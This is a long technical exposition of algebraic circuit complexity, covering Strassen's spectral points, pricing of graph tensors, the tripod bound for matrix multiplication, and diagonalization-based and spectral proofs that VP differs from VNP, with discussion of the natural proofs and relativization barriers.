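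Each letter stands for a vector of 10 variables. The tensor has four legs, with a and a′ on leg 1, b and b′ on leg 2, and so on. A balanced cut puts two legs on each side. Since the two products share no variables, their ranks add up:

| Cut | Rank of (a·b)(c·d) | Rank of (a′·d′)(b′·c′) | Rank of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs 1, 2 and legs 3, 4 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Legs 1, 4 and legs 2, 3 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
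| Legs 1, 3 and legs 2, 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Every balanced cut has rank at least 101, but a circuit can compute f with 79 operations. No circuit can use fewer, since joining 80 variables takes 79 gates. With vectors of length q, the smallest of the three ranks is q² + 1, while the number of operations is 8q − 1.

Each product is simple across its own cut, so a lower bound has to control all the balanced cuts together. According to Zhou, the separation proofs, including OpenAI's, do this with spectral prices. These come from a theory of Volker Strassen's, but the preprint probably uses a variant of his definition. On the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow describes the measure in Claude's paper as "a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum" but doesn't discuss OpenAI's. Aaronson thought the techniques in the two papers looked similar, based on the little he had understood a day later.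 Neither post confirms that the preprint uses a variant. The definitions below are Strassen's own, as Zhou states them.

### Combining and comparing tensors

The Kronecker product of two tensors with the same number of legs pairs up their indices leg by leg:

(S ⊗ T)((a₁, b₁), …, (a_k, b_k)) = S(a₁, …, a_k) · T(b₁, …, b_k)

If leg 1 has n indices in S and m in T, it has nm in the product. For graph state sums, taking this product means drawing the edges of both graphs on the same vertices. The triangle is thus the Kronecker product of three single edges, each with just one index on the leg for the vertex it doesn't touch. Multiplying the polynomials of S and T, by contrast, keeps their legs separate and gives a tensor with 2k legs.

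The direct sum S ⊕ T also has k legs. It gives S and T separate variables within each block and adds their polynomials, as in the example f above.

A tensor S is a restriction of a tensor T if you can turn T's polynomial into S's by replacing each variable with a linear combination of new variables from the same block. For example, you can set some variables to 0, or set a whole block to constants, which leaves that leg with a single index.

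Rank fits into this scheme through the diagonal tensors. The diagonal tensor I(r) has the polynomial

X₁,₁X₂,₁⋯X_k,₁ + … + X₁,ᵣX₂,ᵣ⋯X_k,ᵣ,

so all its legs share one label with r values. A restriction of I(r) replaces each of these r terms by a product of linear forms, one per block. The rank of T is therefore the smallest r for which T is a restriction of I(r).

### Strassen's spectral points

A spectral point φ assigns a nonnegative number to every tensor with k legs, according to four rules:

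1. φ(I(1)) = 1.
2. φ(S ⊕ T) = φ(S) + φ(T).
3. φ(S ⊗ T) = φ(S) · φ(T).
4. If S is a restriction of T, then φ(S) ≤ φ(T).

Since I(r) is the direct sum of r copies of I(1), the first two rules give φ(I(r)) = r. The fourth rule then implies that φ(T) is at most the rank of T.

Flattening rank across any fixed cut satisfies all four rules. Tensor rank does not satisfy the third. A single edge with two labels has rank 2, so if the third rule held, the triangle with two labels would have rank 2 · 2 · 2 = 8. But this triangle is the tensor for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices, and its rank is at most 7 because Strassen found in 1969 that seven products are enough.

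Circuit size breaks the third rule in the other direction. With vectors of length q, each of the two products in f takes 4q − 1 operations. Their Kronecker product has edges between legs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, so it is the state sum of a four-cycle. Setting the matrix at leg 4 to the identity turns the four-cycle into the triangle, so Zhou concludes that the four-cycle needs at least order q^(9/4) operations. This eventually exceeds any constant times (4q − 1)², the product of the two circuit sizes. Circuit size is therefore not a spectral point, and a proof has to bound it indirectly.

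Strassen proved that the N-th Kronecker power of S is a restriction of the N-th Kronecker power of T, up to a diagonal factor that grows more slowly than any exponential in N, exactly when φ(S) ≤ φ(T) for every spectral point φ. The largest value of φ(T) over all spectral points φ is the asymptotic rank of T, which is the limit of the N-th root of the rank of T's N-th Kronecker power as N grows.

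Spectral points other than the flattening ranks are hard to find. In *The edge of the asymptotic spectrum of tensors*, Alman, Li and Pratt (2026) call constructing them explicitly a central challenge of the theory, which Strassen founded to study matrix multiplication. But many exist. Zhou proves that, over every field, a continuous path joins any two spectral points, so there are intermediate ones between the flattening ranks of different cuts. In their survey of the theory, Wigderson and Zuiddam (2025) had already extended a connectivity theorem of Strassen's.

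### Prices as distances

The price of a tensor T at a spectral point φ is p(T) = log₂ φ(T), so the price of a Kronecker product is the sum of the prices of its factors.

Write d(i, j) for the price of an edge with two labels between legs i and j. An edge with 2^w labels is the Kronecker product of w such edges, so it costs w·d(i, j). The price of a graph state sum with w bits per label is therefore

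w · Σ d(i, j), summed over all edges.

The numbers d(i, j) behave like distances. Take an edge from i to j and another from j to l. Their Kronecker product is the state sum of a path, uᵀMv. Replacing M, the matrix of variables at j, with the identity matrix leaves uᵀv, which is a single edge from i to l. This replacement is a restriction, so it cannot raise the price:

d(i, l) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, l).

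This is the triangle inequality. Different legs can be at distance 0, so d is a pseudometric. Every distance is at most 1, because a bit shared by all the legs has price 1, and setting the variables at all but two legs to 1 leaves an edge.

If φ is the flattening rank across a cut, d(i, j) is 1 when the cut separates i from j and 0 when it doesn't, so the price is w bits for each edge that crosses the cut. Other spectral points place the legs at distances between 0 and 1, so a set of edges can all contribute to the price even when no single cut crosses all of them.

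### A worked example: the tripod

The triangle is the smallest graph where this makes a difference. A cut of its three vertices crosses at most two edges, so flattening rank gives a lower bound of at most q², which is an exponent of 2. The correct exponent is 9/4. OpenAI's "The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths", posted on 24 November, a day after the preprint, proves that the exponent cannot be lower.

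The proof places the three legs at points of a geometric space and uses the distance between each pair as the price of a bit on the edge joining them. The space must also give a price to every other tensor, including a bit that all three legs share, and these prices must be consistent with restrictions and products. A spectral point must give the shared bit a price of 1, so the final step is to divide all prices by the shared bit's price.

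In the tripod, three arms of length 1 meet at a centre and the legs sit at the tips. The way from one tip to another leads through the centre and has length 2, so the three distances add up to 6. The common bit has price 8/3. After the division each distance is 2/(8/3) = 3/4, and the triangle has exponent

6/(8/3) = 9/4.

With 16 labels per edge, every cut that separates the vertices has flattening rank 16² = 256, while the value at this spectral point is 16^(9/4) = 512.

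The price of the common bit matters as much as the distances. Zhou also gives a price for points in ordinary Euclidean space, which for three points comes to half the perimeter of their triangle. An equilateral triangle with sides of length 2 has the same three distances as the tripod, but its common bit costs 3:

| Spectral point | Sum of the three distances | Price of the common bit | Exponent |
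|---|---|---|---|
| Cut around one vertex | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat triangle with sides 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Tripod with arms 1 | 6 | 8/3 | 9/4 |

So a flat triangle, of whatever shape, does no better than a cut.

No spectral point can do better than the tripod. The fast matrix multiplication methods of October 2026 rest on algebraic identities that constrain all spectral points. For three legs, these identities imply that the 3 × 3 table with entries 1 − 2d(i, j), where d(i, i) = 0, has a nonnegative sum. If the three distances add up to s, the entries add up to 9 − 4s, so s is at most 9/4. For distances that have not yet been divided by the common price, this means that a sum of 6 requires a common price of at least 8/3, which is exactly the tripod's price.

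### Why one price is not enough for circuits

Asymptotic rank and circuit size agree for tensors with three legs, provided no leg has redundant indices. Brand, Curticapean and colleagues (2026) note that this no longer holds for four or more legs, and Zhou's proof of a general comparison shows why.

Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the polynomial of a tensor with k legs. One first splits every intermediate result into parts that have degree 0 or 1 in each block and discards everything else, which multiplies the number of gates by at most a constant that depends on k. Now look at the gates that multiply two linear forms ℓ and m from different blocks. The output must use such products, and removing them one after another gives

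f = Σ ℓⱼ · mⱼ · Gⱼ,

with order s terms. Each Gⱼ involves only the other k − 2 blocks and has a circuit of size of order s. With three legs, Gⱼ is a linear form, so every term is a simple tensor and the rank is at most a constant times s. With more legs, one has to break up each Gⱼ in the same way, and every further pair of legs can cost another factor of s. The rank is thus at most of order s^⌊k/2⌋, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down.

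A product of inner products attains this power, so the comparison cannot be improved in general. It also gives no useful lower bound for tensors with an even number of legs. Zhou shows that a tensor with 2m legs and at most n indices on each has asymptotic rank at most nᵐ. Taking the m-th root gives a lower bound of at most n on the asymptotic circuit size, and a circuit needs that many gates just to read its variables. So a high price at any one spectral point doesn't show that circuits must be large. A proof must also show that the parts of a small circuit have low prices.

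### From prices to circuit size

The parts come from balanced cuts. As the previous section described, one can follow a circuit back from its output to a gate whose variables form one side of such a cut. Splitting off that gate and repeating the process expresses f as a sum of products, each with one factor on each side of a balanced cut. Let f_A be the sum of all the products that use the cut A. There are at most s such products, up to a factor that depends only on k, so f_A has flattening rank at most about s across A.

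A sum of tensors is a restriction of their direct sum, so φ(f) is at most the sum of the φ(f_A). There are fewer than 2ᵏ cuts, so at least one f_A must have a price at most k below that of f. It remains to bound from above the price of a tensor with flattening rank r across A.

Such a tensor has the form P₁Q₁ + … + PᵣQᵣ, with the P's on one side of A and the Q's on the other. One can build it from a graph with two extra vertices, or hubs. One hub, y, has an edge to each leg in A, and the other, z, has an edge to each remaining leg. Each of these edges carries the whole index of its leg. An edge with r labels joins the hubs. Setting the variables at y to the coefficients of the P's and those at z to the coefficients of the Q's produces the tensor. Its price is therefore at most the price of the edges, wherever one places the hubs:

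(edges from A to y) + (edges from the other legs to z) + |y − z| · log₂ r.

If f costs more than the first two terms together, r must be large.

Zhou applies this to graph state sums with Euclidean prices, which OpenAI introduced in another paper of 24 November. An index at a vertex consists of one label for each edge there, so each end of an edge can have its own position. If each edge e has a unit vector uₑ perpendicular to all the others, and its two ends are at uₑ and −uₑ, then every edge has length 2. A graph with M edges and w bits per label therefore has price 2wM.

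With both hubs at the origin, all 2M edge ends are at distance 1 from their hub, and the connections again cost 2wM. This says nothing about r. Now move the hubs a small distance ε in opposite directions. If both ends of an edge are in A, one gets closer to y and the other gets farther away, and to first order the changes cancel. If the edge crosses the cut, its ends belong to different hubs, and both can get closer. What counts is the length of the sum of the crossing edges' vectors, with suitable signs. For c perpendicular unit vectors it is √c. The best direction for the hubs saves 2εw√c, while the edge between them costs 2ε·log₂ r, so for long labels

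log₂ r is at least about w√c.

Flattening rank across a single cut would give wc. The square root is the loss from using one placement of the edge ends for all the balanced cuts at once.

This is still enough. Suppose every vertex has three edges and at least 900 edges cross every balanced cut. Then, for large enough w, the circuit size is at least about 2^(30w), which is the tenth power of the 2^(3w) variables at a vertex. With four times as many crossing edges, the bound would be the twentieth power. For expanders, where c is of order k, the power grows like √k.

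The error term in the previous section comes from the choice of ε, which balances two errors. The first-order estimate contributes an error of wMε/2, which grows as the hubs move apart. The allowance for the 2ᵏ different cuts contributes kδ/(2ε), which grows as the hubs move closer together. Here δ is the price of a bit common to all the edge ends, and it appears because the k above has to be converted back into distances. The choice of ε that minimizes the sum gives a total error of √(wMkδ). In an expander with three edges per vertex, M is 3k/2 and δ has order √(log k), so the total error has order k·√w·(log k)^(1/4).

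With expanders, this argument gives Zhou's exponent of 3/2 for log N. The preprint gets 5/4, so it must estimate circuit size differently in at least some steps. The argument also needs no diagonalization, whereas Aaronson reports that both papers of 23 November end with a diagonalization.

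## How compression and diagonalization give the lower bound

Aaronson describes the preprint's argument as a "compression" or "shortening" followed by a diagonalization, which means constructing an object that differs from everything on a list. A proof of this kind works by contradiction:

1. Assume that the permanent has small circuits. Since it is complete for VNP, every polynomial in VNP then has fairly small circuits too.
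2. Use these circuits to give the polynomials in VNP much shorter descriptions than they seem to need.
3. Construct a polynomial in VNP that differs from everything with such a short description.

The polynomial from step 3 contradicts step 2, so the assumption is false. Aaronson gives no lemmas, so his post doesn't fully explain how OpenAI carries out steps 2 and 3. But simpler arguments of the same kind show what each step has to achieve.

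### Most polynomials need large circuits

Diagonalization needs a polynomial outside the list, and counting shows that there are many. Over the field with three elements, a polynomial in 10 variables in which no variable is squared has one coefficient for each subset of the variables, or 1,024 in total. Each coefficient has three possible values, so there are 3¹⁰²⁴ of these polynomials, nearly 4 × 10⁴⁸⁸.

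A circuit with 50 gates is a list of 50 instructions. Each instruction consists of an operation (addition, subtraction or multiplication) and two inputs, which can be any of the 10 variables, the three constants and at most 49 earlier gates. Each gate therefore has at most 3 · 62² = 11,532 possible instructions, so there are at most 11,532⁵⁰, or about 10²⁰³, circuits. Each circuit computes only one polynomial, so less than a 10⁻²⁸⁵ fraction of the polynomials can be computed with 50 gates or fewer. The same count shows that some of the polynomials need more than 105 gates.

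With n variables there are 2ⁿ coefficients, while the number of circuits with s gates is 2 to a power of order s log s. A typical polynomial therefore needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates.

This count fails over an infinite field, where a circuit can use any of infinitely many constants. But we can fix the wiring and treat the constants as variables. Fifty gates have 100 inputs in total, so the circuit has at most 100 constants, and each coefficient of the output is a polynomial in these constants. Polynomials in 100 parameters cannot fill a space of 1,024 dimensions, just as a polynomial curve cannot fill a plane.

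For example, a circuit with one open constant t might compute

t · (1 + t·x) = t + t²·x.

The coefficients (t, t²) lie on a parabola. The polynomial x has coefficients (0, 1), which are not on it, so this wiring cannot produce x for any t. There are only finitely many ways to wire 50 gates, and together the resulting thin sets still miss almost all of the space. This dimension argument works for up to 511 gates, which have at most 1,022 constants.

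### Picking one hard polynomial

Counting proves that hard polynomials exist but doesn't give an example. To get one, we can choose the coefficients one at a time. We start with all 10²⁰³ or so circuits over the field with three elements. For the first coefficient, we choose whichever of 0, 1 and 2 the fewest circuits produce, so at most a third of the circuits agree with our choice. We choose each later coefficient in the same way, counting only the circuits that agree with every choice so far.

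Each choice leaves at most a third of the remaining circuits. Since 3⁴²⁶ is greater than 11,532⁵⁰, no circuit is left after 426 choices. The other 598 coefficients can all be 0. The resulting polynomial differs from the output of every 50-gate circuit in at least one of its first 426 coefficients.

This is a form of diagonalization that needs fewer coefficients than there are circuits. In Georg Cantor's original version, the new object differs from the first item on the list in its first place, from the second item in its second place, and so on. Doing that here would take a separate coefficient for each circuit, and a polynomial with 1,024 coefficients doesn't have enough.

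The hard part is to place a polynomial like this in VNP. Any polynomial f in n variables without squares can be written as

f(x) = Σ C(e) · Πᵢ(eᵢxᵢ + 1 − eᵢ), summed over all e in {0,1}ⁿ,

where e marks the variables in a term and C(e) is its coefficient. If C(e) is easy to compute from e, then f is in VNP. This is the case for the permanent, because it is easy to check whether a term takes one entry from every row and every column.

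Computing the last of the chosen coefficients of the polynomial built above requires knowing the 425 earlier ones and counting the circuits that agree with all of them. VNP allows a sum over exponentially many cases, such as a count of circuits, but it allows only one, and the terms must be easy to compute. Here, each choice depends on the results of earlier counts. Also, a sum in the field with three elements gives the number of circuits only modulo 3, which isn't enough to determine which value is rarest.

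### Why the assumption is not enough by itself

If the permanent had small circuits, one could replace a sum over exponentially many cases with a small circuit, put that circuit inside another sum, and repeat. This is possible because the permanent is complete for VNP, so an assumption about it extends to the whole class. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) compares Valiant's theorem to Stephen Cook's 1971 result that satisfiability is NP-complete, which likewise extends an assumption about satisfiability to all of NP.

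So the assumption makes it easier to place the hard polynomial in VNP, but it also makes everything in VNP easier to compute, which usually prevents a contradiction.

Suppose, for example, that every VNP polynomial with a description of length m has a circuit with at most m³ gates, where the length is the size of the circuit for g plus the number of variables in the sum. We want a polynomial that no circuit with n⁵ gates computes. If we construct it by going through all these circuits, its description must be long enough to contain one of them, so its length is at least about n⁵. The assumption then gives a circuit with about n¹⁵ gates, which doesn't contradict the polynomial needing more than n⁵.

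Allowing larger circuits on the list doesn't help, because the description grows with them. A theorem Ravi Kannan proved in 1982 has the same limit. It shows that for every k, some problem in a class slightly above NP needs Boolean circuits with more than nᵏ gates, but the problem depends on k, so the theorem doesn't give a single problem that needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

A shortening step could close the gap. Suppose that every polynomial of the relevant kind that has a circuit with n¹⁶ gates also has a description of length n⁴ in some suitable language. Then we only need a polynomial of this kind that has no description of length n⁴. If such a polynomial has a VNP description of length n⁵, the earlier assumption gives it a circuit with n¹⁵ gates. The shortening step then gives it a description of length n⁴, which is a contradiction.

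No shortening method can work for every circuit, because there are far more polynomials with circuits of size n¹⁶ than descriptions of length n⁴. The method has to use a special property of the polynomials in the argument, such as membership in VNP.

### A shortening argument for SAT

Complexity theorists have used this combination before. In 1999 Richard Lipton and Anastasios Viglas, building on work by Fortnow, proved a lower bound for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. They showed that no algorithm solves SAT in nᶜ steps, for c less than √2, if its memory grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

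Suppose there were such an algorithm with c = 1.4. Any problem whose solutions can be checked in m steps reduces very efficiently to SAT, so it could then be solved in about m^1.4 steps with very little memory. Consider a problem whose solutions take n² steps to check.

By the assumption, a low-memory algorithm solves the problem in n^2.8 steps. We can divide its run into n^1.4 blocks of n^1.4 steps each. The algorithm answers yes exactly if there is a list of memory snapshots, one for each boundary between blocks, such that, for every block, running the block from the snapshot at its start produces the snapshot at its end. Each snapshot is short because the algorithm uses little memory, so writing the list and checking one block takes only about n^1.4 steps. This computation is much shorter than the original, but it needs the quantifiers "there is" and "for every".

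We can use the assumption again to remove the "for every". Looking for a block that fails is a search problem of size n^1.4, so the low-memory algorithm can solve it in n^(1.4 · 1.4) = n^1.96 steps. The remaining statement has the form "there is a list that passes a check of n^1.96 steps".

So every problem whose solutions take n² steps to check could be recast so that n^1.96 steps suffice. A theorem proved by diagonalization says that this is false for some problems, so the algorithm cannot exist. With c = 1.5 the same steps end at n^2.25, and there is no contradiction:

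| Stage | c = 1.4 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Check a solution of the original problem | n² | n² |
| Solve the problem with little memory | n^2.8 | n³ |
| Guess snapshots and check every block | n^1.4 | n^1.5 |
| Remove "for every" | n^1.96 | n^2.25 |

The shortening reduces the running time to its square root, and each use of the assumption raises it to the power c. This gives a contradiction when c² is less than 2. Later proofs used more rounds of the same steps and raised the limit on c from about 1.41 to about 1.80. Samuel Buss and Ryan Williams proved that no arrangement of these steps can raise the limit further.

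An algebraic proof cannot simply copy this argument. The sum in VNP is a good substitute for "there is a list of snapshots", because it can add up the contributions of all possible lists. But "for every block" has no efficient substitute. The blocks' contributions have to be multiplied together, and computing all n^1.4 of them brings the total work back to n^2.8. The preprint therefore has to save work in some other way.

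### Shortening a sum over labels

One way to shorten a sum over labels requires no assumptions. Zhou describes it for the related problem of counting cliques, which are groups of vertices all joined to each other. The idea comes from an algorithm by Vassilevska Williams and Zamir.

Suppose a circuit has to add up L(x, y) · R(x, y) over two bits x and y. One can swap the bits in R and correct for the difference:

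Σ L(x, y)·R(x, y) = Σ L(x, y)·R(y, x) + (L(0,1) − L(1,0)) · (R(0,1) − R(1,0)).

The terms with x = y are the same in both sums, and the correction accounts for the other two. In matrix form, the identity on two bits, which has rank 4, equals a swap plus a matrix of rank 1.

The swap is useful when the sum has a third label z. If L contains a factor A(x, z) and R contains a factor B(y, z), the swap turns the second factor into B(x, z). Both factors now depend on x and z, so a circuit can first multiply their tables entry by entry. This replaces two tables with one, which removes one edge from the graph.

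With n labels instead of two, each label has log₂ n bits, and a separate correction for every bit would produce too many terms. In Zhou's version, the identity on pairs of labels is a combination of about n^ε partial swaps plus a remainder. The identity has rank n², but the remainder has rank at most O(n^(2−δ)), where δ > 0 depends on ε. All the coefficients are integers, so the decomposition works over every field, including those of characteristic 2.

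A pattern with nine vertices has at most 36 edges, and each partial swap removes at least one, so the process ends after at most 36 rounds. ε has to be small enough that the growing number of sums doesn't cancel the speedup. Trying all labellings would take about n⁹ operations. Dividing the vertices into three groups and using fast matrix multiplication takes about n^(27/4), and the swaps bring the exponent slightly below 27/4.

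That is a modest saving for a fixed number of vertices. Assuming that the permanent has small circuits helps much more, because we can then also replace whole sums with circuits.

Spectral points can also show that a shorter description exists. By Strassen's duality theorem, if every spectral point gives a tensor a value of at most v, then the tensor's N-th Kronecker power is a sum of about vᴺ simple tensors when N is large. The triangle with two labels has 8 terms, so its N-th power has 8ᴺ. The largest value any spectral point gives it is 2^(9/4), or about 4.76, so about 4.76ᴺ simple tensors are enough.

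Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that the spectral measure in Claude's paper leads to two cases, one settled by a rank argument and the other by diagonalization. A natural reading is that if the measure is high, rank gives a lower bound, and if it is low everywhere, there are short descriptions, which diagonalization then rules out. Aaronson has the impression that the two papers use similar techniques, so OpenAI's proof plausibly has the same structure, but he doesn't mention the two cases.

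### Where the exponent 5/4 could come from

In the example with n¹⁶ gates, the exponent b was fixed at 16. For a bound above every polynomial, the shortening must still outweigh the losses as b grows. It does so for b up to a small constant times (log n)^(1/4), so the preprint's bound rules out circuits of size n^b for the permanent even when b grows at that rate. The exponent 5/4 is 1 plus the 1/4 in this limit.

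Aaronson gives the exponent without its derivation, but one can work out what would produce it in an argument like the one in the previous section, which uses expanders with k vertices and w bits per label. There, log N has order w, and the logarithm of the circuit size has order w√k. If labels of about k bits are long enough, the logarithm of the circuit size has order k^(3/2), which is (log N)^(3/2). If cruder estimates required labels of k² bits, log N would have order k² and the logarithm of the circuit size would have order k^(5/2), which is (log N)^(5/4).

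A weaker bound for the cuts would have the same effect. With labels of k bits but a gain of only k^(1/4) instead of √k, the circuit bound would have order k^(5/4), and the exponent would again be 5/4. So we can't tell from the exponent alone which step is responsible, or whether the preprint uses parameters of this kind at all.

Whatever the obstacle is, it lies in the proof and not in the permanent, because OpenAI's bound of 24 November is larger.

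### Earlier diagonalization in algebraic complexity

Diagonalization goes back to the beginnings of complexity theory, and Fortnow surveyed it in 2000. Recent work in algebraic complexity had used it to study how hard lower bounds are to prove, rather than to prove lower bounds for circuits.

*Iterated Lower Bound Formulas* (Santhanam and Tzameret, 2024) considers the Ideal Proof System, or IPS. A proof in this system is a single algebraic circuit showing that some polynomial equations have no common solution, and the size of the proof is the size of the circuit. For instance, x = 0 and 1 − x = 0 cannot both hold. The circuit that computes y₁ + y₂ proves this, because it gives 0 when both inputs are 0 but 1 when the inputs are x and 1 − x.

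Santhanam and Tzameret constructed a sequence of logical formulas that have no polynomial-size IPS proofs exactly when VP and VNP differ. Each formula states that IPS has no short proof of VP ≠ VNP for some other input length. This is a diagonalization because the formulas concern the power of the same system that is supposed to prove them. To show that the lack of short proofs implies VP ≠ VNP, they used Grochow and Pitassi's theorem that lower bounds for IPS imply lower bounds for algebraic circuits.

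Before November, this equivalence linked two open questions. Now the separation of VP from VNP implies that the formulas have no polynomial-size IPS proofs, at least over fields to which both results apply. *Efficient adversaries* (2026) points out that this conclusion holds only for infinitely many input lengths, so IPS might still have short proofs for many other lengths.

Lu, Santhanam and Tzameret proved an unconditional result about AC0[p]-Frege, a logical proof system whose lines are constant-depth formulas that can also count modulo a prime p. They adapted the same diagonalization to the known bounds for the permanent against constant-depth circuits, and showed that AC0[p]-Frege has no efficient proofs of formulas stating that these bounds are hard to prove by constant-depth algebraic proofs.

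This work contains no compression step that one could have reused for the permanent, and it differs considerably from the preprint, which uses diagonalization to prove a circuit lower bound itself.

### The natural proofs barrier

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why a large class of methods was unlikely to prove strong lower bounds for Boolean circuits. Many proofs identify a property that the hard function has but no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a reasonable share of all functions have the property and there is an efficient way to check it from a function's full table of values.

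Such a property would be a test for randomness. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist, which have small circuits but whose tables no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A natural property would hold for a reasonable share of truly random functions and for none of the pseudorandom ones, so checking it would tell them apart. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, there are no natural proofs against polynomial-size circuits.

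The counting argument isn't natural in this sense. Almost all polynomials in 10 variables have the property "needs more than 50 gates", but the obvious way to check it is to go through about 10²⁰³ circuits, even though the polynomial has only 1,024 coefficients. Diagonalization avoids the barrier differently, by picking out one polynomial. The property "is the polynomial that this construction produces" holds for almost nothing else, so it is useless as a test for randomness. Aaronson thinks this is why both papers should evade the barrier.

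The algebraic version of the barrier replaces the test with an equation in the coefficients. Let a polynomial have the form

T₀₀x₀y₀ + T₀₁x₀y₁ + T₁₀x₁y₀ + T₁₁x₁y₁.

If the polynomial T₀₀x₀y₀ + T₀₁x₀y₁ + T₁₀x₁y₀ + T₁₁x₁y₁ is a product of a linear form in the x's and a linear form in the y's, then T₀₀T₁₁ − T₀₁T₁₀ = 0. For example, (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + 2y₁) gives 1 · 2 − 2 · 1 = 0. The inner product x₀y₀ + x₁y₁ gives 1, so it can't be written as a product of this kind. Rank methods are larger versions of this example, because a matrix has rank at most r exactly when all its (r + 1) × (r + 1) subdeterminants are 0, and determinants have small circuits.

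An algebraically natural proof that the permanent is outside VP would use an equation of this kind that holds for the coefficients of every polynomial with small circuits but fails for the permanent's. The circuit that evaluates the equation would have to be small compared with the number of coefficients. The barrier would be a theorem that no such equations exist.

This barrier is less certain to exist than the one in the Boolean case. Researchers have found efficiently computable equations for the polynomials in VP and VNP that have bounded integer coefficients. But they have also shown that if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, there are no efficiently computable equations for all of VNP. The preprint's bound is much too small to meet that condition, and even a bound that met it would not settle the question for VP.

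If the barrier exists, diagonalization isn't the only way around it, since Zhou's proof separates the classes without it. The prices in his argument don't obviously come with an efficiently computable equation, which may be why the argument isn't algebraically natural either.

### The relativization barrier

The other classical barrier applies to diagonalization. An oracle is a subroutine that answers a certain kind of question in a single step. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A proof technique relativizes if it still works when all algorithms can use the same oracle. Such a technique cannot settle P versus NP, because its conclusion would have to hold for both oracles. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) gives this as its example of a formally stated barrier, as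 opposed to an author's remark that a method doesn't extend.

The first oracle solves problems so hard that an algorithm with access to it gains nothing from being able to guess solutions. The second either contains a hidden string of length n or contains none. An algorithm that can guess finds the string at once, while any other algorithm may have to ask the oracle about all 2ⁿ candidates.

Ordinary diagonalization relativizes. It typically builds an algorithm that differs from every algorithm on a list by running each one and changing its answer, without looking at how it works. If the listed algorithms use an oracle, the new algorithm can use it too, so the argument still holds. This is why many complexity theorists had stopped expecting diagonalization alone to separate classes like P and NP.

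For algebraic circuits, an oracle could be an extra type of gate that computes some difficult polynomial in one step. Aaronson suspects that there is an explanation of how the two proofs avoid an algebraic version of the barrier, but says he can't give it yet. The first commenter on his post asks whether such a version exists.

The argument of the previous section, at least, doesn't relativize. It relies on finding a gate of intermediate degree, which is possible because a multiplication combines only two factors. A gate that computes a whole graph state sum takes variables of degree 1 and outputs a polynomial of degree k in one step, so there may be no gate of intermediate degree and no balanced cut to use. The lower bound also becomes false, since one such gate is enough to compute the sum. If OpenAI's compression step splits circuits in a similar way, that step would be where the proof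 uses more than diagonalization.

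## The same separation from growing tensor exponents

Zhou's paper proves VP ≠ VNP without diagonalization. For any fixed graph, the circuit size of the state sum is at most a fixed power of the number of variables, however many labels the edges have. Zhou proves that the power needed grows without limit as the graphs get larger, and that this growth alone separates the two classes.

### Asymptotic circuit size

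Write C(T) for the circuit size of a tensor T. The N-th Kronecker power of T has the same number of legs, but a leg with n indices now has n^N. The asymptotic circuit size is the rate at which the cost grows:

C̃(T) = lim sup C(T^⊗N)^(1/N), as N → ∞.

The N-th power of a single edge with q labels is an edge with q^N labels, which takes 2q^N − 1 operations. The N-th root of this count tends to q as N grows, so the factor 2 disappears and C̃ = q. For the triangle with q labels, C̃ = q^(9/4).

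The definition uses a lim sup, the largest value that the roots approach infinitely often, because nobody has shown that the roots always converge. The corresponding roots for rank do converge, because the rank of a Kronecker product is at most the product of the ranks. This bound does not hold for circuit size, and C̃(T) can be larger than C(T).

The polynomial f = (a·b)(c·d) + (a′·d′)(b′·c′) from the section on prices is an example. With vectors of length q, its circuit size C(f) is 8q − 1. If N is even, setting some variables of the N-th power to 0 leaves the state sum of a four-cycle with q^(N/2) labels, which takes at least order q^(9N/8) operations to compute. So C̃(f) is at least q^(9/8). For q = 2³², C̃(f) is at least 2³⁶, while C(f) is 2³⁵ − 1.

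### Worst-case exponents

Suppose T has k legs with at most n indices each, where n is at least 2. The exponent of T is the number e for which C̃(T) = n^e. Let g_k be the least upper bound on the exponents of all graph tensors with k legs, whose edges may have different numbers of labels. Let t_k be the same bound for all tensors with k legs.

In the triangle, each leg has n = q² indices, so q^(9/4) is n^(9/8) and the exponent is 9/8. No graph tensor with three legs does worse. Zhou gives these values and bounds over every field:

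| Legs | Graph tensors, g_k | All tensors, t_k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9/8 | between 1.154 and 1.195 |
| 4 | at least 9/8, less than 2 | at least 1.154, less than 2 |
| k, for large k | at least order √k | at most order k/√(log k) |

Since every graph tensor is a tensor, g_k is at most t_k, and both bounds in the last row apply to both exponents.

The complete graph largely determines both. Let T be any tensor with k legs and n indices on each. We can build T from a star with any leg i at the centre. Leg i has an edge with n labels to every other leg, and it applies the coefficients of T to the labels it receives. If we build k copies of T this way, with a different leg at the centre each time, every pair of legs is joined by two edges with n labels each, which are equivalent to one edge with n² labels. So the k-th Kronecker power of T is a restriction of the complete graph with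 n² labels on each edge, and a small circuit for the complete graph gives a small circuit for every tensor. This comparison shows that t_k is less than twice g_k.

The upper bound comes from circuits for complete graphs, which Zhou constructs in rounds, building on the algorithms behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Suppose the complete graph on k vertices with q labels has circuits of size about q^(e·k²). Each round multiplies e by about 1/√2 and replaces k by more than its square, so log k at least doubles. After r rounds, log k has order 2^r and e has order 2^(−r/2), or 1/√(log k). Each leg has q^(k−1) indices, so the exponent of the complete graph has order k/√(log k).

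In *Beyond Bilinear Complexity* (2026), Brand and colleagues had already connected such exponents with Valiant's conjecture. They proved that VP would equal VNP if the circuit size of a Kronecker product were always at most the product of the circuit sizes. For example, when k is even, the edges of the complete graph split into k − 1 perfect matchings of k/2 separate edges each. The state sum of a matching is a product of inner products and takes kq − 1 operations. Under the rule, the complete graph would take fewer than (kq)^(k−1) operations, which for fixed k is a constant times the number of indices on a leg. Its exponent would therefore be 1, and every t_k would be less than 2.

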